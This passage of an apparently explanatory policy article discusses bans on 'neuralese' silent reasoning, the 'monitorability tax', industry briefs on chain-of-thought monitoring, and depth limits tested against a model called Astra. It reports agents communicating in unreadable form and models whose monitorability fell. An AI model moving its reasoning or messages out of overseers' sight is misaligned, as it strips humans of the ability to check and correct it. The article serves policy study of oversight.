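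Under the ban, Microsoft would forgo any time and tokens that silent reasoning saves. Scribner cites a July 2026 study in which agents that communicated without words finished tasks four times faster and generated 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens. Their accuracy was up to 14.6% higher, though Zhang and Emu's experiments suggest that such gains may come more from the extra computation than from the content of the messages. If customers come to expect that speed, a company that keeps the ban could lose business to rivals without one.

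On December 8, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that safety measures couldn't wait. In Scribner's summary, Smith said that agents already talk to each other in their own language, but did not specify which agents do this or how common it is, so nobody outside can check the claim. The passage Scribner quotes makes a narrower claim, that models are "increasingly doing their reasoning internally rather than overtly expressing their reasoning steps". Astra's results support this narrower claim, but they are not evidence that agents have a private language.

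The industry as a whole has not gone as far. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues called for more research and investment in monitoring chains of thought. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised developers to prefer designs that need written reasoning for long calculations until other methods provide similar insight. But the advice applies only "all else equal", and a company considers loops because it expects other benefits from them. OpenAI has said it won't accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. The system card doesn't give the limit, so outsiders can't tell when OpenAI has reached it.

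IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up by keeping its models' reasoning readable, and argues that the right policy depends on the size of this tax. If it is small, voluntary agreements may be enough. If unreadable models become much cheaper or more capable, each company will be tempted to switch before its competitors do, and governments may have to act. In experiments so far, silent reasoning has seldom produced much better answers, so the tax has mostly been in speed and cost. Nobody has published a comparison at the scale of Astra.

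A commitment could also cover both depth and test results, as a commenter proposes in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. The commenter thinks that tests of monitorability alone would make models look safer than they are. A depth limit alone isn't enough either, because Astra's monitorability fell sharply although its depth stayed within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A strict limit would also forbid DiffusionGemma, which people can monitor fairly well. Developers could therefore use a depth limit to decide when a design needs extra scrutiny, and build a deeper model only if smaller versions pass demanding tests that outsiders have checked. They would still have to test shallow models for a decline like Astra's.
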